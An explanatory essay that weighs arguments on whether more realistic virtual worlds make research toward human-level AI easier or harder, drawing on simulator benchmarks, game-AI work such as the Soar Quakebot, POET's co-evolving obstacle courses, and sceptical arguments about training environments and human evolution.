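# Do more realistic virtual worlds make human-level AI research harder or easier?

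## What virtual worlds, realism and human-level AI mean here

A virtual world is a computer-run environment in which an AI system, called the agent, perceives its surroundings, acts on them and experiences the results. Examples include video games, robot simulators, digital copies of real houses, and scenes that some neural networks now generate frame by frame as an agent moves through them. Researchers use virtual worlds because training in the physical world is difficult. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) list the reasons in *Habitat*, which introduced a simulator of home interiors. A real robot learns no faster than real time, can hurt itself or bystanders, costs money to run, seldom encounters the rare cases worth testing, and never faces exactly the same conditions twice.

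Some of the people who build these worlds want better robots, and others want human-level AI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, find many definitions of that goal but near-agreement on the core abilities, which are learning, applying knowledge to quite different problems, pursuing goals independently, remembering, and abstract and common-sense reasoning. Researchers usually call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and use "human-level" loosely for the same thing. Neither term implies that the machine knows everything or is conscious.

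### Observation, action, reward

An experiment from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows how an agent interacts with a virtual world. For *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) built a room in Unity, a commercial video game engine. The room holds a bed, a tray and a few small objects. At every step, the agent receives a text instruction, such as "put a spaceship on the bed", and an image of the room from its own point of view. It then picks one of 26 actions for moving, looking around, and gripping, lifting or lowering things. The simulator computes the result and returns the next image. The agent earns a reward if the toy spaceship ends up on the bed, but the episode ends with no reward if it puts the wrong object on the bed or the tray.

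Learning from such rewards by trial and error is reinforcement learning. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and training gradually makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually has to choose its actions without seeing the full state of the world, such as a bed that is in the room but behind it.

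Hill and colleagues also built a flat version of the task, a nine-by-nine board that the agent sees whole from above. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and picks up an object by stepping onto its square. A well-trained agent needs about six actions to find a toothbrush on the board and about twenty in the room.

### Realism and complexity

Realism, or fidelity, is how closely a virtual world matches the real one in looks, physics, tasks or social life. Complexity is how much there is to learn in a world, whether or not it resembles reality. A world can have one without the other, though adding detail tends to raise both and people often confuse them. The board game Go has no scenery or physics, yet it kept AI researchers busy for decades. Schlangen (2019) points out in *Language Tasks and Language Games* that a computer can model a board game completely but the inside of a house only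 approximately. A Go program therefore reproduces Go perfectly but very little else of the real world. By contrast, a photorealistic empty room closely matches the real world in looks, but an agent would have nothing to learn there except where the walls are.

*Unity* (Juliani, Berges and colleagues, 2018), written at the company that makes the engine, divides complexity into four kinds. Sensory complexity is the richness of what the agent sees and hears, which is high for a self-driving car on a busy street. Physical complexity concerns how the agent can move things and how they respond, as when a robot hand turns a cube in its fingers. Task-logic complexity is the difficulty of working out what to do, as in Go, where the possible moves multiply quickly and it is hard to judge who is ahead. Social complexity comes from other agents, which may talk, compete or cooperate, as in the coordination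 needed to build a modern city.

By this scheme, the room with the bed has a fair amount of sensory complexity and some physical complexity, though less than it seems, since the motion for lifting an object hardly depends on its shape. The task logic is simple, and there is no social complexity because the agent is alone.

A world can also be realistic in one respect and crude in another. Savva and colleagues sent their agents through three-dimensional scans of real buildings, so the views were close to photographic. But the agent's body was a cylinder 20 centimetres across and 1.5 metres tall. It could turn left or right by ten degrees, go forward 25 centimetres, or stop.

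Schlangen reprints eight features that Adams and colleagues proposed in 2012 for environments meant to foster general intelligence. None of them requires the world to look real. In their proposal, the world is open and changing, with diverse objects that interact, regularities on several time scales, other agents whose behaviour matters, and varied and novel tasks. The agent has complex but limited interaction with the world, limited computing resources, and a long, continuous existence.

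### From toy blocks to generated worlds

Programs for chess and checkers date from the 1950s, and one of the first virtual worlds with objects in it was a tabletop. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a simulated robot arm, a box, and some toy blocks and pyramids. When Winograd typed "pick up a big red block", the program first found a space for the green block on top of it and moved the green block there. The arm existed only on a television screen, and the program stored its world as a list of facts about which block was red and which supported which. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) argues that it would have been folly to try to give a program everything a person knows, so he chose "a tiny bit of the world" and covered it in depth. He wrote SHRDLU's skills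 by hand, whereas later agents learned theirs by trial and error.

Other researchers at MIT planned to build a collection of such micro-worlds and eventually join them. The plan assumes that competence in the whole world divides into competences in its parts, which researchers can develop separately and then combine. If that is false, success in many small worlds may never produce competence in the whole one. Schlangen sees modern simulators as successors to that plan and thinks the same objection may apply to them.

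Commercial games later offered much larger worlds at consumer prices, and Laird and van Lent (2000), in *Human-level AI's Killer Application*, proposed them as the place to pursue human-level AI. The first games to become a standard test were older and far simpler. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, gave researchers a common interface to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and receives the change in score as its reward. Bellemare and colleagues deliberately chose simple games, which they considered within reach of near-term methods but still hard enough to be interesting. Even so, a program would need about 10⁷⁵ steps of simulation to examine every possible course of play one second ahead. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017)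 credits DeepMind's Deep Q-Network as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

Three-dimensional platforms followed, most of them built on existing game engines. VizDoom came from the shooter Doom, DeepMind Lab from Quake III, and Project Malmo from the building game Minecraft. Each kept the limits of the game it came from. Juliani and colleagues criticize DeepMind Lab's decades-old graphics and physics and Minecraft's blocky visuals and rudimentary physics, although they credit Malmo with great flexibility in the tasks it allows.

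Virtual worlds gained realistic interiors in 2017, when the Allen Institute for AI released AI2-THOR, in which agents wander through kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms. Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* attributes the change to graphics technology from films and games. Habitat followed in 2019 with scanned buildings. ThreeDWorld concentrated on physics, such as the behaviour of liquids and of objects with both rigid and soft parts. But Daniel Yamins, one of ThreeDWorld's developers, told the magazine in 2022 that even the best simulator was "much less real than the real world".

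Scanning or modelling rooms one at a time is slow, so developers turned to procedural generation, in which a program assembles new scenes from rules and a stock of parts. *Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (2026) cites ProcTHOR, which produces large numbers of interactive interiors this way. Generated worlds do not use a hand-written game engine. Instead, a world model, which is a neural network trained to predict how a world changes in response to actions, produces each new view as the agent acts. Google DeepMind (2024) presented its Genie 2 model as a remedy for a shortage of rich and varied training environments. The model two generations later, described in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, supports around a minute of continuous interaction.

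Other developers use AI to build scenes that a conventional physics simulator can run. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), which describes one such system, proposes judging generated worlds both by how they look and by whether agents can act and learn in them.

### Three senses of "harder"

"Harder or easier" can refer to how much work it takes to build and run a world, how hard it is to learn in it, or how much closer success in it brings human-level AI.

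Building a virtual world takes time and specialised knowledge, as Juliani and colleagues note. Running one takes computing power. Speed is usually measured as throughput, the number of steps of experience a simulator produces per second on given hardware, and it matters because some learning algorithms need billions of steps. The Atari emulator runs at 60 frames per second in normal play and at up to 6,000 at full speed. On a single graphics processor, one Habitat process drew 4,093 frames per second at 128 by 128 pixels and 848 at 512 by 512, while five processes together passed 10,000 at the smaller size. Earlier indoor simulators ran at between tens and a few hundred frames per second. Roberts, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SPEAR* that SPEAR, a photorealistic simulator on the Unreal game engine, delivers 73 frames per second in full high definition, which they count as ten times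 faster than comparable tools. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a generated world, ran at 24 frames per second, according to *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS keynote.

A billion frames take about two days at 6,000 frames per second but more than five months at 73, unless the researcher runs many copies in parallel. Much of the difference comes from larger images. The Atari emulator produces about 200 million pixels a second, Habitat about 220 million at its higher resolution and SPEAR about 150 million, though on different machines from different years. More accurate physics also slows a simulator down. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that accuracy generally improves when a simulator advances time in smaller steps, and each extra step takes computation.

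For larger comparisons, researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP per second measures a computer's speed. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁰ FLOP in a day.

The difficulty of learning in a virtual world depends on the task as much as on the scenery. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2022, agents with a GPS and compass could reach a given point in an unfamiliar Habitat building more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Agents succeeded around 30 to 40 per cent of the time on navigation tasks with instructions such as "go past the kitchen to retrieve the glasses". Tasks that required handling objects were even harder.

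What an agent learns in a virtual world may also be of little use outside it. For robots, the standard measure is the simulation-to-reality gap, the drop in performance when an agent trained in simulation acts in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and define it, for a policy π, as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the difference between its expected return in the simulator and in reality. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two worlds. The distinction matters because a robust policy can work well despite a mismatch, while another may score highly in simulation only by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. A small performance gap does not imply human-level AI, since a robot may transfer one skill perfectly and have no others.

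The Atari games always took little computing power to run, but they were hard to learn in 2012, when no method that Bellemare and colleagues tried did well on all of them. Agents have since beaten human scores on every game in the collection, as Juliani and colleagues record in a revised version of their paper, though Agent57, the best of them at the time, needed orders of magnitude more training time than people on many games. This work produced excellent players of Atari games but did not solve the separate problem of human-level AI. A photorealistic house, by contrast, could be slow to run and need a lot of computing power, but pose problems closer to those that people actually solve. So a researcher who calls realism a burden because of the computing power it requires need not disagree with one who welcomes it as a source of better problems.

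## The view that more realistic worlds make the research easier

Proponents generally argue that research on human-level AI needs problems that only a broad mix of abilities can solve. Realistic worlds provide such problems, while most practical tasks are too narrow. They add that a virtual world does this more cheaply than a robot laboratory, and that its developers can make it richer as agents improve, so researchers don't have to solve the whole problem at once. Laird and van Lent based most of this case on commercial games in 2000, and later writers extended it to algorithmically generated worlds.

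### Games as a source of problems

Laird and van Lent, both at the University of Michigan, began by complaining that over thirty years AI had split into specialised areas whose successes hid a lack of progress towards human-level AI. They blamed this on applications, which hardly ever need the generality of human thought because a narrow program is cheaper and easier to build. It is also unclear whether the techniques in narrow programs are the right parts for a general one.

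They first looked to military simulation. Training four pilots for an attack mission can require more than twenty aircraft plus air controllers, so in 1991 they began working on software pilots to fly the other aircraft. Their group demonstrated fully autonomous software pilots in 1997. The software had to apply military doctrine, coordinate with other pilots and replan in flight. But working with the simulators required a lot of money and background knowledge, and most of the funding went to fielding systems. A computer game, by contrast, cost $49.95, and it was easy to find experts on it.

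Laird and van Lent wanted games with characters in a virtual world, and they surveyed seven genres for roles that human-level AI could fill. They excluded chess and Go because those games exercise only a few abilities, such as search.

| Genre | Examples | Roles for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Doom, Quake | Enemies, partners |
| Role-playing | Baldur's Gate, Everquest | Enemies, partners, support characters such as shopkeepers |
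| Adventure | Zork, Monkey Island | Support characters, a director who adjusts the story |
| Strategy | Warcraft, Starcraft | Individual units, the opposing commander |
| God games | SimCity, The Sims | Citizens and other units |
| Team sports | Madden NFL | Players, the opposing coach, commentators |
| Individual sports | ESPN Extreme Games | Competitors, commentators |

An enemy in an action game has to navigate, plan and react at human speed with human-like senses. It should struggle to see a player in a dark room but easily spot one against a bright hallway, though it may not recognise who it is. A partner has to work out what the human player wants and eventually understand speech, whereas the games of the time offered a few fixed commands such as "follow me". An opposing commander has to schedule production and guess the player's plan. Developers mostly made up for weak commanders by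 giving them extra units or information.

Laird and van Lent saw the most promise in support characters, which were then among the crudest kinds of character and recited canned replies. A convincing shopkeeper plays a human role in the world, so it needs many abilities at once, from language to realistic movement. Researchers could work up to such characters through a series of increasingly hard problems, without a "Manhattan Project" to build human-level intelligence in one go.

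Supporters of this view argue that more realistic worlds require more complex behaviour from their characters. This is true of only some kinds of realism. Characters need more intelligence if they are to remember insults, but better lighting in a corridor does not require a cleverer enemy.

The other argument is that commercial games save researchers work and money. Laird (2002), in *Research in Human-Level AI Using Computer Games*, rejects robots, the obvious alternative, because robotics researchers must solve many difficult problems of sensing and movement that have little to do with cognition. A simulated world avoids those problems but still requires decisions in real time. Laird concedes that building a realistic world is expensive and slow, and involves much work outside AI. However, the games industry had already built such worlds, and researchers could buy them for the price of a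 game.

Laird (2001), in *Using a Computer Game to Develop Advanced AI*, adds that games avoid a common criticism of simulation research because someone else built them. Researchers who write their own simulator tend to include whatever is easy to simulate. Game designers simplify too, though, so this answers only part of the criticism. In the shooter Quake II, for example, a weapon that a player picks up reappears in the same spot 30 seconds later.

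### The Soar Quakebot

The group's main demonstration was a computer-controlled player, or bot, for Quake II, a game in which players run through rooms and corridors, collect weapons and first-aid kits, and shoot one another. The game's own bots won through superhuman reactions and aim, but Laird wanted one that would outthink people. His bot had more than 800 if-then rules and ran on Soar, a general decision-making system that researchers had been refining for about twenty years.

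The game sent the bot new sensory information ten times a second, and Soar made 30 to 50 decisions a second. Some of Soar's rules propose an action or goal, others choose among the proposals, and others carry out the choice. For example, if the bot senses no enemy and lacks a good weapon, a rule proposes collecting items. Soar cannot carry out that goal directly, so it breaks the goal into smaller ones, such as getting a particular weapon, going to the next room and turning to face the item, until it reaches movements the game can execute.

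Expert players also anticipate their opponents, so the group added rules for prediction. Suppose the bot sees an enemy heading for a small room that contains a health item. It models what the enemy can sense and applies its own tactics to that model to simulate the enemy's next moves. It predicts that the enemy will take the item, find that the room has only one exit, and come back through the hallway. The hallway has no place to hide, so the bot continues the simulation until the enemy reaches a room. The bot then waits beside the door and shoots the enemy from the side or back. If the enemy's next moves become too uncertain, the bot stops predicting.

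In informal tests, people compared versions of the bot with human players. Laird reports that versions with extremely accurate aim, or decision times under 25 milliseconds, seemed less human than versions with poorer aim that took 100 milliseconds to decide.

The Quakebot shows that a cheap game can pose real problems of memory, planning and reasoning about another player. Soar used only 5 to 10 per cent of an ordinary 400-megahertz computer. But realistic graphics didn't help the bot, because it read the positions of players and items from the game's internal data instead of seeing them. Walls were still difficult because the game stored them as polygons, so the group had to give the bot its distance from the nearest surface in four directions. People also wrote all the bot's tactics, and it predicted an enemy's actions by assuming that the enemy used the same tactics.

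Laird came to think that characters in action games have little to do and are "essentially computerized punching bags". The group's next project used the engine of another shooter, Unreal Tournament, which cost $20 with its editing tools. The human plays a ghost trapped in a house. The ghost can lift a match or a sheet of paper but nothing heavy, so the player has to coax, threaten or frighten the other characters into moving things. The group added temperature to the game and gave the characters bodies that cool down and tire. This project fits the argument better than Quake does, because the researchers made the world more realistic in ways that would require more intelligent characters.

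### The forecast that AI would replace graphics

Laird and van Lent expected the games industry to need human-level AI soon. They wrote that the graphics race in action games "seems to have run its course" and that better AI was becoming the new point of comparison. A year later, Laird predicted that the emphasis on graphics would last another two to three years. Sony's first PlayStation, from 1995, drew 300,000 polygons a second and the PlayStation 2 drew 66 million, and Laird thought further gains would barely improve the experience of playing.

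Laird's forecast "didn't quite work out", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1*, a retrospective published fourteen years after the article's 2001 reprint. Laird repeated the forecast to The Economist five years after first making it. Six months later the PlayStation 3 went on sale, and the graphics race continued.

The retrospective partly explains the failure with an example from the shooter Halo. Two Halo developers told a 2002 conference that when they doubled an enemy's health, test players reported that it seemed more intelligent. Players judged intelligence largely by difficulty, which a developer can raise by changing one number. More ambitious AI was also risky, because players remember the one time a character does something stupid. Online video later exposed such mistakes to a wider audience.

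The industry did not need human-level characters, so it had little reason to pay for research on them. This weakens the commercial argument, because Laird and van Lent had hoped that competition between games would bring in more funding.

The failed forecast weakens the research argument less. Researchers needed virtual worlds, and they got them from the many platforms later built on game engines, from DeepMind Lab to SPEAR. The longer the graphics race lasted, the more visual realism researchers got without paying for it, so in this respect the failed forecast helped them. But Laird and van Lent also expected commercial games to provide a series of harder research problems, since players would keep demanding better characters. Without that demand, richer game worlds did not bring harder problems, and researchers had to design many of the tasks themselves. Much of the later work also gave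 the agent the human player's role, as with the Atari games, whereas Laird and van Lent had proposed research on the characters.

### Virtual embodiment

Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment*, arrive at a similar proposal from the study of language. They start from the grounding problem: a dictionary defines words only through other words, so someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone. Embodiment theories in cognitive science hold that people avoid this problem because meaning rests on perception and action. On this account, a machine learns what "bumping into a wall" means by bumping into walls. A physical robot would take far too long to learn this way, because the learning methods of 2016 needed millions of examples for tasks that people find trivial. Kiela and colleagues therefore propose giving virtual agents these experiences in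 a virtual world.

The main advantage Kiela and colleagues claim for virtual worlds is that their complexity can grow with the abilities of their agents. They grade the possible stages from Type 0 to Type 5, none of which requires photorealism. At Type 0, agents perform basic actions and can read at least part of the world's true state. Type 1 agents lose that access and have to rely on what they perceive. Type 2 adds planning and strategy. Type 3 adds chance events and several senses, and Type 4 adds several goals that the agent must weigh against each other. Type 5 combines all of these, as animals do in the physical world. Kiela and colleagues judged that most work had not gone beyond Type 1.

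They also state that an agent's "performance ceiling" depends on the complexity of its environment. This is hard to dispute in one sense, because an agent cannot learn from its environment what is not there. But an agent in a more complex environment may not get anywhere near the higher ceiling.

The premise about language has held up less well. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, says AI has developed in the opposite order from animals, starting with language and vision, then learning to operate software through its visual interface, with action in the physical world still to come. Language models became highly capable without first acting in a physical or simulated world. Virtual worlds could still be the next step for them, and the survey treats continued self-improvement across simulated and real environments as an open problem.

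### AI-generating algorithms

Laird and van Lent relied on game studios to make the worlds, but in a more ambitious version of the view, an algorithm makes them. Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them. On the other, they write an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts from simple ingredients and learns the rest.

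Clune gives two main reasons to take the second route seriously. The first is that learned systems have tended to replace hand-designed ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers first wrote programs by hand, then let machines learn how to use hand-designed features such as edge detectors, and from about 2012 let them learn everything. The second is that the method has already worked once, since evolution is a simple process that produced the human mind, though doing so took an enormous amount of computation.

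Clune describes three pillars of an AI-GA. The first is searching for good neural network architectures, meaning the ways a network's parts connect. The second is learning the learning algorithm, so that an agent gets better at picking up new tasks. The third is generating effective learning environments, which Clune considers the least studied and probably the hardest.

Environments belong on the list because, in Clune's view, people will almost certainly have to train a general agent instead of programming one. Someone must then find the right worlds and the right order for them, which may depend on what the agent has learned so far. Doing this by hand would be slow, expensive and limited by human understanding. Having agents compete in one fixed world isn't enough either. Such self-play produced superb Go players, but Clune argues that no amount of it will produce an agent that can drive,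 write poetry or do science, because Go doesn't require those abilities.

Clune opposes telling the algorithm to favour whichever worlds produce the most intelligent agents. In an example he takes from the researchers Stanley and Lehman, anyone who tried to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would fail, because every bacterium scores zero. Clune prefers an open-ended process, which keeps producing new challenges and solutions with no final target. In nature, gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microbes that live inside them. Clune expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one of the generated worlds.

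### How POET makes worlds and agents together

Wang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2019) tried this on a small scale in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Their agent is a two-legged walker that crosses an obstacle course in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network receives 24 measurements, including ten distance readings, and controls four joints. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses small amounts for tilting and motor effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. A few numbers define each course, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of its ground.

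POET starts with flat ground and a random network, then repeats three operations. It improves each agent on its own course by testing 512 randomly altered copies of the network and shifting the weights towards the changes that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the score on the course, εᵢ for the i-th random change, σ for the size of the changes, n for their number and α for the learning rate.

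The second operation creates new courses. Once an agent scores at least 200, POET can copy its course and slightly change the numbers that define it. It keeps a new course only if an existing agent scores between 50 and 300 there, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours courses unlike those it has already made. Up to 20 courses are active at once, and new ones replace the oldest. In the third operation, POET tries every agent on the other courses and replaces a course's current agent if another does better.

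One such exchange shows why this helps. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright version back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The original agent, which stayed on flat ground and trained with the same amount of computation, never learned to stand and scored 309.

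Wang and colleagues then took hard courses that POET had solved and trained new agents on them directly. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough hills and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The agents learned to stop in front of an obstacle because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried starting agents on flat ground and moving them through steadily harder versions of the target course. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed on the two higher ones.

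Both comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the targets were courses that POET had already solved. In the second comparison, the rival method received as much training as POET had spent on the target's line of ancestors, not counting POET's training on unrelated courses. The stronger evidence is that POET solved no course at the highest difficulty when transfer was switched off.

POET supports the claim that worlds should grow more complex along with their agents. It provides little evidence about realism, because its courses never came to resemble real terrain, and Wang and colleagues chose the walker partly because it was fast to simulate. Even so, each main run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

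Clune sees another limit in how POET describes worlds, which lets it widen a gap but not create a door, a game of chess or a sound. He wants a description that can express any possible learning environment, and suggests using neural networks to generate the environments. In an early test, one such network produced images to train a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to a person, yet the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones. Training material evidently doesn't have to be realistic to be useful. But Clune also suggests that keeping generated worlds within a simulator of real physics would narrow the search and make the resulting skills more relevant to our world.

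Clune calls the programme "a bet on learning in simulated worlds" and leaves open how to reward a generator for making good worlds and whether enough computing power will exist in time. He worries little about the gap between simulation and reality, because he thinks a truly general AI would learn quickly enough to adapt to the real world. That may be right, but it doesn't help an agent that still falls short of general intelligence.

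### Recent statements of the view

Since 2025, the most prominent advocates of this view have been companies that build world models. Google DeepMind (2025) called such models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they let agents train in an unlimited curriculum of rich simulations. Google's *Project Genie* explains that earlier agents mastered specific environments such as chess or Go, but AGI must cope with the diversity of the real world. Google used the "stepping stone" phrase again for Genie 4 in October 2026. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objected that convincing fake worlds do not show that AI understands the real one.

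*Our Path to Superintelligence* (Cameron, 2026), written for the world-model company Odyssey, comes closest to combining the older arguments. Cameron argues that more complex games, such as Minecraft and StarCraft, allow greater intelligence to emerge, but that each game limits its agents because it stays the same as they improve. A learned world could change along with its agents. In Odyssey's PROWL-1 system, an agent searches a game for situations that the world model predicts badly, and the model then trains on those failures. As the model improves, finding its remaining errors requires a better agent.

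This resembles POET, with a neural network in place of the list of obstacle sizes. Cameron says the evidence is "clear" that a brain's environment has an outsized effect on what it can become, but cites narrower results. In one, a world model improves when an agent looks for the model's mistakes. In the other, five StarCraft units learn to fight as a team. Odyssey has a commercial interest in the conclusion, as does Google, which offers Project Genie to paying subscribers.

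## The view that more realistic worlds make the research harder

Many sceptics agree with Clune that an agent's surroundings shape what it can learn. Some think that human-level AI would need a very rich world, which nobody knows how to build. Others think that researchers can study the important problems in simple worlds, and that realism mostly makes the research more expensive. The two groups disagree about whether realism is necessary, but both views imply that building ever more realistic worlds is a poor shortcut to human-level AI.

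### Shah's objection

In 2019, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded that Clune's plan was a natural way to pursue general AI, given how quickly computing power was growing. But the plan needs so much training data that researchers would have to simulate most of the environments, and Shah suspected this made the plan harder than it looked. He thought the complexity of the real world was crucial to the evolution of human intelligence, and that simulating anything complex enough would be very difficult.

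Shah offered this as an intuition, without figures, but he did name a world that fell far short, *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019). It is modelled on online role-playing games, in which many players share one lasting world. Its agents live on a map of square tiles. At each step an agent can move one tile and make one of three kinds of attack. It eats by stepping onto forest tiles and drinks by standing next to water, and it dies if its health runs out. An emptied forest tile has only a 2.5 per cent chance per step of growing food again, so agents have to compete. They earn one point for every step they stay alive.

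Even this world produced some interesting behaviour. Suarez and colleagues trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then merged pairs of populations, and the agents from larger populations always did better. When they trained eight separate groups on one map, the groups spread out into different regions to avoid each other. However, an agent that can only walk and fight has no use for tools or language. Suarez and colleagues write that competition magnifies what an environment already offers but cannot make up for a poor one, much as jungles produce more kinds of life than deserts. They did not try to simulate physics exactly, which they considered computationally infeasible.

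Clune concedes that the worlds may have to be complex, but predicts that researchers will work out what environments contributed to evolution and reproduce only that, saving orders of magnitude of computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already considered the objection that the simulation must closely copy our ancestors' surroundings. They agreed that a physically realistic world would need far more computing power than a toy one, and that simulating it accurately down to the microscopic level was infeasible. Using robots in the real world would not avoid the problem, because at real-time speed they might need millions of years to repeat the important steps of evolution. But Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. They thought a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would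 probably be more efficient than one that also rewards quick reflexes and sharp eyesight.

This is plausible, but it depends on designers knowing which features of a world reward reasoning. If they don't know, the only model with a record of success is nature, which they don't have the resources to copy.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked in 2020 how common suitable environments are. His argument uses the loss landscape, a way of picturing what training does. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions, and the loss is a single number for how badly the network does on its training task. Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as its altitude. Training starts somewhere on the map and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

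θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L(θ) for the loss, ∇L(θ) for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α for the size of the step. The process can end in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss, even if very different weights would give a much lower loss.

Ngo asks two questions about any training environment. The first is how much better a generally intelligent network would do there than a narrow one, which in the picture is how far the generally intelligent settings lie below the rest of the map. The second is how easily training could reach those settings, which depends on where the slopes lead and how deep the hollows are along the way. POET's crouching walker shows the difference between the two on a small scale. Standing up would have scored higher, but training on flat ground alone never got it there.

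According to the easy paths hypothesis, many environments give general intelligence a large advantage and allow training to reach it readily. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones that combine many separate tasks. If so, a network trained in most worlds would develop only narrow, specialised skills. Shah pointed out that this could happen even if general intelligence were the best possible solution in almost every environment, because training might never find it.

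Which hypothesis is right also depends on the training method. A perfect optimiser would reach the lowest point regardless of what lay in between. Ngo assumes methods similar to today's, applied to networks with few built-in assumptions about how to think, so what they learn depends mainly on their environment.

Ngo's main evidence comes from games. People expected chess to require general intelligence, and later games seemed to demand more of it, but researchers who trained programs on chess, Go and StarCraft got excellent players that were of no use for anything else. A network gets feedback only on the tasks it trains on, and a large network can memorise much of what it sees, even when the feedback is random. Researchers can add more tasks, but never anything close to the full range they would want a general AI to handle. Ngo expects some help from regularisation, a family of techniques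 that discourage memorising, but he doubts that anyone knows whether it can produce the breadth that lets people do mathematics, which they did not evolve to do.

Supporters of richer worlds draw on the same history, since Clune argues that Go programs are narrow because Go is narrow. But StarCraft is much more complex than chess, and the agents trained to play it were still narrow. Ngo therefore asks how anyone who claims to have found tasks that strongly favour general intelligence is in a different position from earlier researchers who thought the same about their own tasks.

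The hard paths hypothesis is compatible with realism being useful. Ngo mentions realistic simulation as one of the features that people have proposed as the missing ingredient, along with competition between agents and certain kinds of human feedback. But researchers may take a long time to find out which features matter, and may then struggle to build them. If flexible hands matter, for example, a virtual world needs objects that an agent can handle in almost any way it likes, and Ngo judged in 2020 that the best video games were far from supporting this. Someone might also have to supply thousands or millions of example theories before an AI learned to reason scientifically instead of repeating known science.

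### What human evolution can show

Nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce general intelligence, but it did. Ngo argues that this is only weak evidence for easy paths to general intelligence, because of a selection effect. Only generally intelligent beings can ask whether their environment could produce general intelligence, so they will always find that it could, whether such environments are common or extremely rare.

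Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with two scenarios. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which develops on most planets with life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either case, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

Philosophers have not settled whether our existence is evidence about which scenario is true. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so our own success does not help to choose between the scenarios, and Ngo's argument works. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy scenario has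 about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so our existence becomes overwhelming evidence for it, and Ngo's argument fails. But this assumption has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

Ngo allows that our history would still favour easy paths if a careful search turned up nothing special about it. He finds plenty of candidates:

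- large social groups, and the need to coordinate when hunting
- the extra calories from meat, especially cooked meat
- sexual selection, including the possibility of infidelity
- long childhoods and close ties to parents
- the benefits of teaching, and of noticing when others break norms
- dexterous fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses

If intelligence needed all of these factors together, a suitable training environment would be hard to design. There are probably other factors that nobody has identified. Most of the known ones concern social life, and the rest concern diet and the body, so a virtual world could look exactly like the African savannah and still lack nearly all of them.

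To get around the selection effect, Ngo imagines giving another species as many neurons as a human has, without making its brain larger or heavier or making it use more energy. Its brain then evolves for about a hundred million years, while its body stays fixed and no humans are around. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expects that almost all would gain new specialised skills but that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many are too solitary to benefit much from communication, or lack the limbs to use complex tools. Others might soon exploit their rivals so successfully that further intelligence would bring little benefit.

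Nobody can run this experiment, so Ngo's answer is a guess, and he admits that it doesn't fully escape the selection effect. Chimpanzees share so much with us that we would learn little more from their success than from our own, and even distant relatives may share something crucial with us, such as sexual selection. Observing that elephants, which are social, long-lived and able to handle objects, have not become as intelligent as people doesn't help much either, because, as Ngo points out, if they had, they would now be asking why primates had not.

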